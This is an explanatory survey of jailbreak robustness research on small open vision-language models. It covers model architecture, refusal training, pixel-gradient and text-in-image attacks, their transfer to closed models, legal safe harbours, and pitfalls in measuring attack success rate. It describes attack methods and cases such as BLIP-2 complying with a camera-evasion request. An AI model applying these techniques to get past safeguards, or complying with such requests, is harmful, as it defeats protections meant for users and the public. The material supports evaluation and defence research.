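# Small open multimodal models as testbeds for jailbreak robustness research

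## Vision-language models, jailbreaks and the small open models used to study them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total. Developers train many VLMs to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

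Much of the published research on jailbreaks through images uses small models whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. These small models are cheap to run, and researchers can inspect them. The products that most people use run on larger models, often with private weights. When researchers study a small model to learn about other models, the small model is a testbed, and the model or product they want to draw a conclusion about is the target system.

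### From image to answer

LLaVA-1.5, a VLM from October 2023, shows the usual construction. Give its version with 7 billion parameters (7B) a photograph of a street and ask how many cars are in it. Three components then work in turn:

1. The vision encoder is a network called CLIP, which OpenAI had earlier trained on pictures with captions. It cuts the photograph into 576 small squares and turns each one into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers that describes the square in its surroundings.
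2. The connector, a small trained layer or two, turns each of these vectors into a longer one of 4,096 numbers. That is the format in which the language model takes in words.
3. The language model, Vicuna, receives the image vectors and the vectors of the question in one sequence. It gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, adds one token to the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete.

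In symbols, answer = LLM(P(E(image)), question), where E is the vision encoder and P is the connector. The language model receives the connector's output instead of the image's pixels.

Developers build this type of VLM, called adapter-based, by attaching a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. These two parts are the backbones. *How Many Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a safety evaluation of 21 VLMs, describes training that usually has two stages. The first teaches basic visual understanding, and the second teaches the model to follow instructions about images. The connector between the backbones varies a good deal across models. The first LLaVA had a single linear layer, while InstructBLIP has a Q-Former, a small network that condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors.

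Developers train natively multimodal models on images and text together from the start of pretraining. Some of these models have no separate vision encoder. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) gives Chameleon and Fuyu-8B as examples. Chameleon turns images and text into one stream of discrete tokens, while Fuyu-8B feeds raw squares of the image into the language model through a simple projection. Without a separate encoder, the formula simplifies to answer = Transformer(image tokens and text tokens).

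In practice, it is hard to separate natively multimodal models from language models with an added vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls the whole Gemma 4 family natively multimodal, yet every size except the 12B has a vision encoder whose weights stay frozen during pretraining. In the 12B, a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces an encoder of 550 million. The Chinese developer Qwen advertises "early fusion training on multimodal tokens" for Qwen3.5 but lists the model's type as a language model with a vision encoder. According to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), Qwen3.5 maps the visual features into the language space once, and a tightly integrated backbone then processes the image and question jointly.

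Papers use the terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls the encoder-plus-connector design "late fusion" and does not count it as native modelling, while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) gives LLaVA, which has that design, as an example of "early fusion". It is therefore safer to check whether a separate encoder processes images before they reach the language model, and when images were introduced in training. Neither detail shows whether the later safety training included images.

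### How safety training produces refusals

After pretraining, a language model continues text. It has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, because the training objective does not reward refusal. Developers add that tendency afterwards, typically in two steps. They first fine-tune the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, which makes it more likely to refuse similar requests. Then people or another model compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred ones more likely.

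A model's refusal of harmful requests is a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as its other abilities. It works best on requests that resemble the training examples. A commercial product may add separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, but a downloaded checkpoint (one saved set of weights from a training run) has none unless the researcher adds them. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without such filters to see how the model itself behaves.

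An adapter-based VLM starts with the refusals its language model learned, generally from text alone. That refusal training never covered image vectors. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, identifies this as one reason VLMs are easier to jailbreak than language models alone. Training on image data can also weaken existing refusals. Tu and colleagues tested this by giving 100 harmful requests to both language models and the VLMs built on them, with GPT-3.5 labelling the answers. They concluded that the vision-language training of the time weakened safety in most cases.

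That was in 2023. Google DeepMind now reports "minimal policy violations" for Gemma 4 at all sizes, for both text and image input, but has not published the rates.

### Two kinds of image jailbreak

Weng and colleagues sort image jailbreaks into two groups, which differ in what the attacker needs to know.

In the first group, the attacker computes changes to the pixels. Every step from the pixels to the next-token probabilities is differentiable, so someone who has the weights can compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make a compliant answer more likely. The attacker takes many small steps along the gradient, looking for a change δ that maximises the probability of the harmful answer given image + δ, usually under a limit on how far any pixel may move. With a tight limit, the image looks the same to a person as before, but with no limit it can look like noise.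 Text gives an attacker less room because words come in discrete units that can't be changed by small amounts.

Attacks in the second group use content that a person could also read. The attacker moves the harmful part of the request from the text into the image, as written words or a depicted scene, so that the remaining text looks innocent. These attacks don't require gradients, but they rely on the model failing to refuse content in an image that it would refuse as text, and on it being able to make out what the image contains.

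White-box access means access to a model's weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Black-box access means access only to inputs and outputs, as a customer of a commercial service has. Attacks that use readable pictures work with either kind of access. Pixel attacks need gradients, but an attacker with black-box access can compute the image on an open model and try it on the closed one, or query the closed model many times and estimate the gradient from its answers.

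An attack is universal if a single input, such as one image, works with many different harmful requests. An attack transfers if it is developed on one model and also works on another. Neither property implies the other. For example, an image may make the model it was developed on comply with hundreds of harmful requests but have no effect on other models.

### What counts as small and open

Definitions of "small" vary. Hugging Face's blog post *Vision Language Models (Better, faster, stronger)* uses the word only for models under about 2 billion parameters that run on consumer graphics cards. Here it includes models up to about 13 billion parameters, because the safety literature relies heavily on VLMs built around 7B and 13B language models.

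The parameter count quoted for a model can be lower than its total. A VLM's name often gives only the size of its language model. InstructBLIP with the 7B Vicuna, for example, has 8B parameters in total. Gemma 4's E2B has 2.3B "effective" parameters but 5.1B in all, because the effective count excludes large lookup tables that need little computation. Another Gemma 4 model uses only 3.8B parameters for each token but has to keep 25.2B in memory, so it is not small in the sense used here.

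"Open" means that anyone can download the weights. SmolVLM2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are all released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Open models don't always come with full details of their training data. Hugging Face lists the datasets used to train SmolVLM2 and the share of each, while Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's pretraining data only in broad categories.

The first four models in the table are the older standard testbeds, and the other four are in current use. Sizes are total parameters unless marked otherwise.

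| Model | Released | Small sizes | Vision encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | January 2023 | about 3B to 12B | CLIP or EVA-CLIP | OPT or FlanT5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | April 2023 | 8B, 14B | EVA-CLIP | Vicuna or LLaMA-2-Chat |
| InstructBLIP | May 2023 | 4B, 8B, 12B, 14B | EVA-CLIP | FlanT5 or Vicuna |
| LLaVA-1.5 | October 2023 | 7.2B, 13.4B | CLIP | Vicuna 1.5 |
| SmolVLM2 | February 2025 | 256M, 500M, 2.2B | SigLIP | SmolLM2 |
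| InternVL3.5 | August 2025 | 2B and 8B, among others | InternViT | Qwen3 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 (series) | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B (nominal) | unnamed on the model card | Qwen3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | by early April 2026; 12B by July | 5.1B (E2B), 8B (E4B), 12B | 150M encoder; none in the 12B | Gemma 4 |

Weng and colleagues chose LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL (an older Qwen model) because security researchers already used them widely. More recently, Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, ran fourteen open models between 0.5B and 9.7B parameters, including SmolVLM2, InternVL3.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 E4B and the older LLaVA-1.6. They tested whether models recognise dangerous scenes, so the study shows which small models safety researchers now use but doesn't measure how easily these models can be jailbroken.

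Developers write very little about safety training. The model card (the page that accompanies the download) for SmolVLM2 2.2B lists prohibited uses, including harassment and disinformation, but describes no safety training. The card for Qwen3.5-2B doesn't describe any either, outside its benchmark tables; Qwen recommends the model for prototyping, fine-tuning and research. Google DeepMind gives the most detail. It names the content that Gemma 4 should not produce, such as hate speech and instructions for real-world harm, and mentions "train-time mitigations" without explaining them. Its account of the training data also mentions "refusals", but these concern questions the model should decline to avoid making up an answer.

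In the older testbeds, refusal behavior depends a good deal on the underlying language model. MiniGPT-4, for example, has versions built on Vicuna and on LLaMA-2-Chat. Meta gave LLaMA-2-Chat extensive safety training, whereas Vicuna is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations shared by users and learned to refuse largely by imitation. Results reported for "MiniGPT-4" in two papers may therefore come from models with quite different refusal behavior.

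### From testbed to target system

The choice of testbed can reverse a conclusion about which of two attacks is more effective. Weng and colleagues ran the same attacks on six open VLMs with 200 harmful requests and computed the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (here GPT-4) counts as successful. On MiniGPT-4 with a 7B language model, an attack that puts readable text in pictures succeeded in 19.5% of attempts, and a pixel attack that estimates gradients from queries succeeded in 50%. On Qwen-VL, the text-in-picture attack succeeded in 85.5% and the pixel attack in 7%. With a different judge, a classifier trained to spot harmful answers, all but one of these rates dropped, some by half or more, but the ranking of the two attacks on each model did not change.

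Another pixel attack in the same benchmark succeeded in 62.5% of attempts on the 7B MiniGPT-4 and in 8% on Qwen-VL. Weng and colleagues had computed the attack image on a group of MiniGPT models that included the 7B MiniGPT-4, so the first figure measures a white-box attack and the second measures transfer. The gap may reflect this difference in access as much as any difference in robustness.

Researchers measure whether an attack transfers by taking images made on model A and counting how often they work on model B. A finding about model A, such as that training on images weakens refusals or that one defence beats another, generalises if a fresh study of model B reaches the same result. An attack can fail to transfer even when the weakness generalises, since an image computed on A may do nothing to B while a new image computed on B breaks it just as easily. An attack can also transfer when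 a finding does not generalise. For example, an image may work on both models for different reasons, and a defence that fixes A may leave B exposed.

A target system may differ from the testbed in size, in how its developers connected the vision and language components, in its refusal training, and in the filters around it. Some findings will hold despite all of these differences, but others will fail with a change in size alone, so the question is when a result on a testbed supports a conclusion about a target system.

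## Why researchers choose small open models

Researchers often test jailbreaks on small open models, even though attacking a commercial model is the most direct way to find out how easily people can jailbreak it. Some want to know about the small model itself, because people use it. Others use it as a stand-in for a larger or closed model that they can't examine as closely.

Researchers study small models either for their own sake or as stand-ins for larger ones. If a 4B model that runs on phones answers harmful requests, its users face that risk whether or not any larger model shares the weakness. A conclusion about a larger model, or about VLMs in general, holds only if the finding generalises. Researchers blur the two purposes when they test two or three small models and then write about "VLMs".

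Most of the usual reasons for choosing small open models are about what researchers can do with them, and don't establish how closely the models resemble a target system.

### Access to weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each level of access permits. Black-box access is enough to run test sets, attacks written by hand and attacks computed on another model. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and most studies of internal representations need white-box access.

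Gradients matter because finding no jailbreaks by hand is weak evidence of safety. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of all possible images, and a search along the gradient finds failures that guesswork would miss. Access to the model also lets a researcher study one component at a time. When a commercial product refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model, an input filter or the user interface. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists this ambiguity as one of the difficulties of testing closed systems.

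Customers of a closed product can't access its gradients, so a white-box test may uncover weaknesses that none of them could exploit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues for black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because queries to the real system show how it would behave in practice. Experiments on a different model may not show this, even with full access to that model.

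Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods find more problems even in a system that its developer will only offer as a black box. They add that attackers created several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Those were text attacks, and image attacks may transfer less well. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have white-box access to the target system itself, either on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs the auditor's computations without releasing the weights. Where developers grant this access, researchers have much less need for an open model as a stand-in.

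### What the experiments cost

A model's memory use is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes stored for each. Researchers usually run models at 2 bytes per parameter, while full fine-tuning takes about 16.

| Parameters | Weights alone (2 bytes each) | Full fine-tuning (about 16 bytes each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 32 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 112 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |

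Training with Adam, the usual method for updating weights, takes 16 bytes per parameter because it stores four 4-byte numbers for each one: the weight, its gradient, and running averages of the gradient and of the gradient's square. Hugging Face's model card *BLIP-2, OPT-2.7b, pre-trained only*, for a version of BLIP-2 with a 2.7B language model, shows the same fourfold increase, from 14.43 GB for the weights at 4 bytes per parameter to 57.72 GB for training.

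A pixel attack needs much less memory than fine-tuning because it changes only the image. It uses the model's weights to compute the gradient for the pixels, but it doesn't store gradients or running averages for the weights. A 224 by 224 image with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 numbers, which take about 2.4 MB at 16 bytes each. Attacking a 7B model therefore takes 14 GB plus the activations, compared with 112 GB plus the activations for full fine-tuning. Skipping the weight gradients also saves about a third of the computation in each step.

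A university group can run white-box attacks on small open models. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) used two VLMs built on 13B language models and two 48 GB workstation graphics cards. Each model takes up about 28 GB. A 70B model would need three such cards for its weights alone and 24 for full fine-tuning.

These limits are less strict than the table suggests. At 4 bits per parameter, a 70B model shrinks to 35 GB, and a researcher can fine-tune a small set of added weights while keeping the rest frozen. But compression changes the model slightly, so its refusals may differ from the original's. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) name compression as one possible reason for the weak security of small models.

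Small models are also cheap enough to test in large numbers. Wang and colleagues put 70 harmful questions to 59 text-only models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 12 attack methods (one of which was simply asking the question) and running each experiment five times. Counting one final answer per question in each run, that comes to almost 250,000 answers. A study of this size can show that a result holds for one model family and fails for another, which a single expensive experiment on a large model can't. But it covers only small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

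### Repeating a training run with one change

Two released VLMs from different developers usually differ in their language model, vision encoder, image data and safety training, so any of these could explain a gap in their robustness. A researcher who can afford to train VLMs can build two that differ in only one respect, as the developers of the Prismatic family did.

Researchers can retrain a small model to test how a training method affects robustness. In most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, models fine-tuned only on example answers were 10–40% more robust than counterparts that also went through direct preference optimisation, a form of training on preferred answers. But other people had trained those models, and the counterparts may differ in more than the extra stage. A group with a 2B model could train it both ways on the same data and see whether the difference remains. Few groups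 outside the large companies could do that even once with a 70B model.

Researchers have limited control over small models too. Academic groups rarely repeat the pretraining of a backbone, which costs far more than attaching an encoder to a finished language model. They can vary the connector, the image data or the safety fine-tuning, but they mostly start from an existing language model. The same change might have a different effect on a model with more thorough refusal training. Comparing large released models doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show what causes differences in robustness. A controlled result on a small model at least gives researchers a specific effect to test in the next experiment.

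### A checkpoint that stays the same

A downloaded checkpoint doesn't change, so another group can rerun a test on the same weights years later, check the original result for errors, or try a new judge. With a commercial service, the provider can alter or withdraw the model at any time. Longpre and colleagues say researchers often need lasting access to an unchanging model.

Even when researchers keep a copy of the model they test, other parts of the experiment may still change. Mia and Amini used GPT-5, through ChatGPT, to label some of the models' answers, and nobody outside OpenAI can keep a copy of GPT-5. Wang and colleagues used a downloadable classifier and turned off random sampling in the models they tested, so others can reproduce both the answers and the labels.

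The right to use an open model can also end. Longpre and colleagues point out that Meta reserved the power to revoke researchers' access even to Llama 2, whose licence also ends if someone uses the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. A downloaded copy still works after those rights end, but a university may not want its staff to use it. Models under the Apache 2.0 licence carry less of this risk because the developer can't withdraw the licence at will.

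### Testing without a provider's permission

In early 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited much of the work involved in jailbreak research. A company could suspend a researcher's account or take legal action. Longpre and colleagues report suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They give this as a reason Llama models are popular among red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, because red-teamers can run these models on their own machines, where nobody can close their account. This evidence comes from their own experience and informal talks with colleagues. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it leaves out people whom the terms had deterred from such research altogether.

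They proposed a safe harbour in which companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also protect these researchers' accounts, either by letting universities and nonprofits vet the researchers in advance or by offering a transparent appeal after a suspension. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, although the scope remained somewhat unclear.

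Access was still patchy in 2026. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if third parties bring claims. It covers only systems that these organisations own or control. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects outside testers by application and that some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*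 reports that AI safety research lacks the protections that ordinary software security research has.

Researchers who work locally avoid these problems, but they don't test the systems with the most users. Longpre and colleagues treat this as a loss, because researchers would prefer to test deployed systems and some choose less important problems for fear of the consequences. Researchers can partly address this by developing a test on an open model and then briefly confirming the results on the closed one, under whatever permission is available. This takes far fewer forbidden queries than doing all the work on the live service.

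### Small models in everyday use

People also run small models on phones and wearables and in cars. A cloud provider can trace the requests that reach its servers, but when a model runs offline, its developer can't see the requests. These devices also have little computing power to spare for filters. Wang and colleagues give these as reasons to study small models for their own sake, so their findings matter even if other models behave differently. In their tests, 61% of the models had an average attack success rate above 40%. Without any attack, 37.3% of the models complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

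It is less clear that jailbreaks matter when users control the model's weights, because they can remove the refusals altogether, a procedure known as abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Someone who can download one of these models has little need for an image designed to jailbreak a model.

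Robustness matters when the attacker and the owner are different people. Suppose a shop uses an open VLM to read photographs that customers send in. A customer can't touch the shop's weights, but if he knows which model it is, he can download the same checkpoint and use it to compute an adversarial image. White-box access is then a realistic assumption, and a test of that checkpoint applies directly to the shop, unless the shop has fine-tuned the model or added filters.

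Finding a weakness in an open model may not lead to a repair, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

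### Old testbeds and new warnings

Nobody seems to have published a count of the models that VLM jailbreak papers use. For text, Wang and colleagues found that most of the models in four large jailbreak benchmarks had more than 7 billion parameters, and only four had fewer than 5 billion. The evidence for VLMs is more scattered, but models from 2023 have clearly stayed in use. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, as well as InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, both with the 13B Vicuna. Researchers sensibly keep using these models because they need to compare a new attack or defence with earlier ones, which were tested on the same models. Each new paper adds to the results available for comparison, which gives later researchers more reason to use these models too.

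A June 2026 university announcement shows where this becomes a problem. In *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (2026) presented Mia and Amini's work at Florida International University as a warning to businesses about their AI agents. The announcement says small businesses often use small models of the vulnerable kind for tasks such as accounting and customer service. It identifies the tested model as BLIP-2.

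Mia and Amini tested MiniGPT-4 and an instruction-tuned BLIP-2, both with the 13B Vicuna. The second is apparently the model usually called InstructBLIP, so both date from the spring of 2023. In one experiment, the models received the beginnings of texts from a dataset for studying toxic language, and automatic classifiers scored their output. In the other, the models answered 150 questions about road traffic and GPT-5 judged the answers. The altered images raised the rate of harmful output to between 1.8 and 2.5 times the rate with an ordinary image, depending on the model and the measure.

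Even with an ordinary image, the classifiers flagged 27–36% of the texts, and GPT-5 rated 30% of BLIP-2's traffic answers and 47% of MiniGPT-4's as harmful. These models had few safeguards to bypass. In the paper's printed example, BLIP-2 receives a request for help evading traffic cameras. With the ordinary image, it repeats the request instead of refusing. With the altered image, it lists steps that include coming to a complete stop at the stop sign.

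The experiments included no agents, closed products or recent models. To support the warning, someone would first have to find out which models small businesses run. BLIP-2 is an unlikely candidate, because the 2.7B version is described on its Hugging Face card as a research release that people should not deploy directly in any application. Researchers would then need to test the models in use with their instructions, filters and tools, and measure what an agent does, such as disclosing a customer's data or making a payment, as well as what it writes. An attacker would also need to know which checkpoint the business runs, or have an image that transfers to it.

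The warning could still be right, because pixel attacks remain possible on current VLMs with downloadable weights. These models may have much better refusal training, but tests on BLIP-2 can't show whether it is enough to stop the attacks. Memory shouldn't prevent researchers from testing this, since the 8B version of Gemma 4 needs 16 GB for its weights, compared with 28 GB for either model Mia and Amini used.

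## What attack success rate measures in a weak model

In Mia and Amini's traffic-camera example, BLIP-2 repeats the request when given the ordinary image and lists steps that may not be useful when given the altered one. Repeating the request isn't a refusal, but it doesn't help either. A researcher could count both answers as successful jailbreaks, only the list of steps, or neither.

Papers use the name attack success rate (ASR) for different quantities because they disagree about what a successful attempt is.

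| A success is | Model repeats the request | Model lists steps that wouldn't work | Model gives working instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| any answer that isn't a refusal | counts | counts | counts |
| compliance, i.e. an attempt at the task | doesn't count | counts | counts |
| a harmful answer that would be of use | doesn't count | doesn't count | counts |

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the absence of refusals. They gave jailbreak prompts to 150 text-only models, each with 1 billion parameters, mainly to find out whether repeated training runs produce the same weaknesses. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Two of the researchers also labelled a smaller sample themselves, separating harmful from harmless compliance. Under their guide, an attempt at a harmful request counts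 as harmful compliance "even when it helps little".

Other papers count harmful content. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested models that can produce images as well as text, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) decided whether each output contained disallowed content. *UniSAFE* calls a safe answer "compliant" because it complies with the safety policy, whereas most jailbreak papers use the word for an answer that does what the attacker asked.

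*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conversations about images, uses a broader definition of harm. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as safe or unsafe, and a safe answer about health, finance or law has to state that it isn't professional advice and remind the user to be careful. Sensible advice about savings therefore adds to the ASR if it lacks the disclaimer. Zhu and colleagues report that models seem to lack safety training for financial advice from the outset, but this finding may partly reflect the disclaimer rule.

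Researchers can also differ in which answers they count as attempts. Chang and colleagues exclude incoherent answers, which matters more for a weak model than for a strong one. Suppose a model gives 30 compliant answers, 30 refusals and 40 gibberish answers. Its ASR is 50% if researchers exclude the gibberish, 30% if they count it as failure, and 70% if they count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success.

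### Compliance and usefulness

An answer can help an attacker only if the model complies, so the probability of a useful harmful answer splits into two factors:

P(useful harmful answer) = P(comply) × P(useful given compliance)

Refusal training mainly affects the probability that the model complies. The probability that a compliant answer is useful depends on the model's knowledge and on how well it follows instructions, and small models tend to be worse at both. With invented figures for a small and a large model, the two ways of measuring success put the models in opposite order:

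| Model | Complies | Useful, given compliance | Useful harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Large | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The small model is worse at refusing, but an attacker gets more help from the large one. Compliance is the right measure for studying refusal training, because the small model's poor knowledge does not affect whether it refuses. The last column is the relevant one for estimating how much harm a model could do.

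Confusing the two columns also leads to mistakes in tracking a single model over time. If the small model's developer improved its knowledge without changing how often it refuses, the useful share of its compliant answers might rise from 25% to 90%. The share of attempts that produce useful harmful answers would then rise from 20% to 72%, while the measured compliance rate would stay at 80%.

Souly and colleagues built the usefulness criterion into StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark aimed at "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model stops refusing but gives the attacker nothing of value. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer is scored on how specific and convincing it is. This is stricter than counting refusals, but it makes the score depend on the model's ability. A low score from a weak model may mean that it refused, or that it tried to comply and wrote nonsense.

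### Models that can't read the picture

A VLM can fail at an earlier step, because it has to make out what a picture contains before it can comply with a request hidden in it. Suppose a small model can read the text in half of the pictures and complies with 60% of those requests. It describes the other half vaguely, so 30% of its answers are harmful. A larger model that reads 95% of the pictures and complies with 40% of those requests gives harmful answers in 38% of cases, so it looks less safe even though it refuses more of the requests it can read.

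If the researcher counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, the vague descriptions count too. The small model's ASR then rises from 30% to 80%, while the large model's rises only from 38% to 43%. So poor reading makes a model look safer or less safe depending on how the researcher defines ASR.

A comparison in *UniSAFE* shows how hard it can be to tell safety from poor comprehension. Lee and colleagues tested Show-o and its successor, Show-o2, on a task that pairs a picture with a harmless-sounding prompt, such as a request to describe the picture, where an accurate answer would put something harmful into words. The attack success rate was 5.31% for Show-o and 39.94% for Show-o2.

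Lee and colleagues hypothesize that part of the increase comes from the language backbone. Show-o starts from Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and Show-o2 starts from the 7B version of Qwen2.5. They support the hypothesis by saying that Qwen models had the highest risk in their evaluation. That claim doesn't quite hold for typed requests, where four other models, including Show-o2, had a higher ASR than Qwen2.5-VL.

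Show-o2 may be better at the task. Show-o scored 27.4% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, and guessing on four-option questions would give 25%. A model this weak may often fail to recognize what is harmful in a picture or to describe it. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between MMMU scores and ASR for text answers across the models they compared, but the four models in their published table give about 0.90. Both figures are consistent with ability raising ASR, but four models is a very small sample, and the models differ in many ways besides ability.

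The paper doesn't separate the effect of the backbone's safety training from that of its ability, since the developers of Show-o2 changed the language model, its size and the vision components together. The published risk ratings do rule out the explanation that Show-o refused more often. The judges rated each response 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless answer, and 2 or 3 for moderate or high risk. Show-o's average rating on this task was 1.04, and 5.31% of its responses were harmful. Because refusals lower the average, Show-o could have refused in at most about 7% of cases, and it gave a harmless answer in nearly nine cases out of ten.

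Another pair of tasks in the same benchmark comes close to a controlled test of reading text in images. Both tasks give the model the same harmful instruction, one as typed text and the other as black text on a white picture. The table gives each model's ASR on both tasks and the largest share of the pictured requests that it could have refused, calculated from the average ratings as before.

| Model | Language model's size | Typed request | Same request in a picture | Refused in a picture, at most |
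|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 1.3B | 15.5% | 0.0% | under 1% |
| Show-o2 | 7B | 54.1% | 13.2% | about 5% |
| Janus-Pro | 7B | 50.3% | 22.6% | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | 48.7% | 47.3% | about 27% |

Qwen2.5-VL's attack success rate was almost the same whether the request came as text or in a picture. Show-o2's rate fell by three quarters when the request moved into a picture, and refusals can't explain the drop. Most likely, Show-o2 often couldn't read the request or didn't treat it as an instruction. It would be wrong, or at least unsupported, to conclude from the pictured requests alone that Show-o2 resists text-in-picture jailbreaks much better than Qwen2.5-VL.

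Lee and colleagues counted refusals in commercial models by searching the first 20 characters of each answer for stock phrases such as "Sorry". If they used the same search for the ratings, an answer that evaded the request without using one of these phrases may have received a 1. Reading a sample of Show-o's answers would show whether they were evasive or just confused.

Lee and colleagues found that on image-producing tasks, such as merging two pictures, open models had an average attack success rate of 27.6%, against 39.2% for commercial ones. They suspect that the open models often didn't understand the instruction. To distinguish safety from failure to follow instructions, they propose a self-awareness score, which is the share of cases where the model's own rating of its output as safe or harmful matches an outside judge's. A weak model can score well without any awareness. If only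 5% of its outputs are harmful and it always answers "safe", it agrees with the judge 95% of the time.

### Recognising danger and acting on it

A more direct approach is to measure whether a model can tell a dangerous input from a harmless one, separately from what it then writes. Barrios and Barrios did this for situational safety, where the user asks an ordinary question and the danger is in the pictured scene. In one example, a user asks for camera settings for photographing trains, with a picture showing either a rail yard from above or the view from the track itself. The measurement problem is the same as for jailbreaks, although the user here isn't trying to get around a refusal.

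They examined six benchmarks that label such scenes as safe or unsafe. For each of their fourteen open models, they computed a risk score, which is the probability of the answer "UNSAFE" relative to "SAFE". For every pair of scenes, they could then check whether the model gives the dangerous scene the higher score and whether it labels both scenes correctly. A model can rank the scenes correctly but mislabel one of them if its scores are all too low or too high, because the label changes at 50%.

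Qwen3.5-2B ranked the two scenes correctly in 88.0% of 600 pairs from the chat part of MSSBench, one of the six, but labelled both correctly in only 40.0%. Twelve of the fourteen models had a ranking rate clearly above their labelling accuracy. Some difference is normal because picking the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one alone, but for ten models the difference was larger than this would explain. For the two best models, a better cut-off would have closed between 32% and 45% of the gap.

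Janus-Pro-1B and SmolVLM2-500M, two of the weakest models, both labelled about 51% of the scenes correctly, which is what guessing would give. But Janus-Pro-1B ranked 76.7% of the pairs correctly, while SmolVLM2-500M ranked only 52.8% correctly. Janus-Pro-1B therefore has some information about the danger that its labels don't reflect, whereas SmolVLM2-500M shows almost no sign of having any. Safety training could plausibly teach Janus-Pro-1B to use that information, but SmolVLM2-500M's visual perception would have to improve first.

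Good ranking didn't lead to useful warnings either. Barrios and Barrios had two models answer the user's question for 150 of the pairs without any safety instruction, and three other models judged whether each answer mentioned a risk. Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk for 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B did so for about a quarter of each, so a user would learn very little from either model's warnings. Both models had ranked at least 92% of these pairs correctly, but the two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is loose.

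The audit also found that some benchmark labels can be predicted without looking at the scene. In MSSBench's chat part, a rule that calls every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe is right 82.3% of the time. On the same test, the rule beat four of seven commercial models and roughly tied with two. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly better, at 88.4%. The rule works because the benchmark's safe pictures are photographs from the COCO dataset, while the unsafe ones come from web searches.

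The two cases in each HoliSafe pair share one picture, so only the request can separate them. Seven of the fourteen models did better on HoliSafe when the picture was removed. In VSCBench, models could not separate the cases by the request alone.

A shortcut in a benchmark doesn't prove that models use it. When Barrios and Barrios padded all the MSSBench chat pictures to the same size, the two best models' scores barely moved. They also selected 88 pairs with matching sizes, on which the size rule drops to 50%. On those pairs, thirteen of the fourteen models still ranked better than they labelled, but the order of the models changed, so someone choosing the "safest" small model might have picked a different one than they would have from the original scores.

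### Errors by the judge

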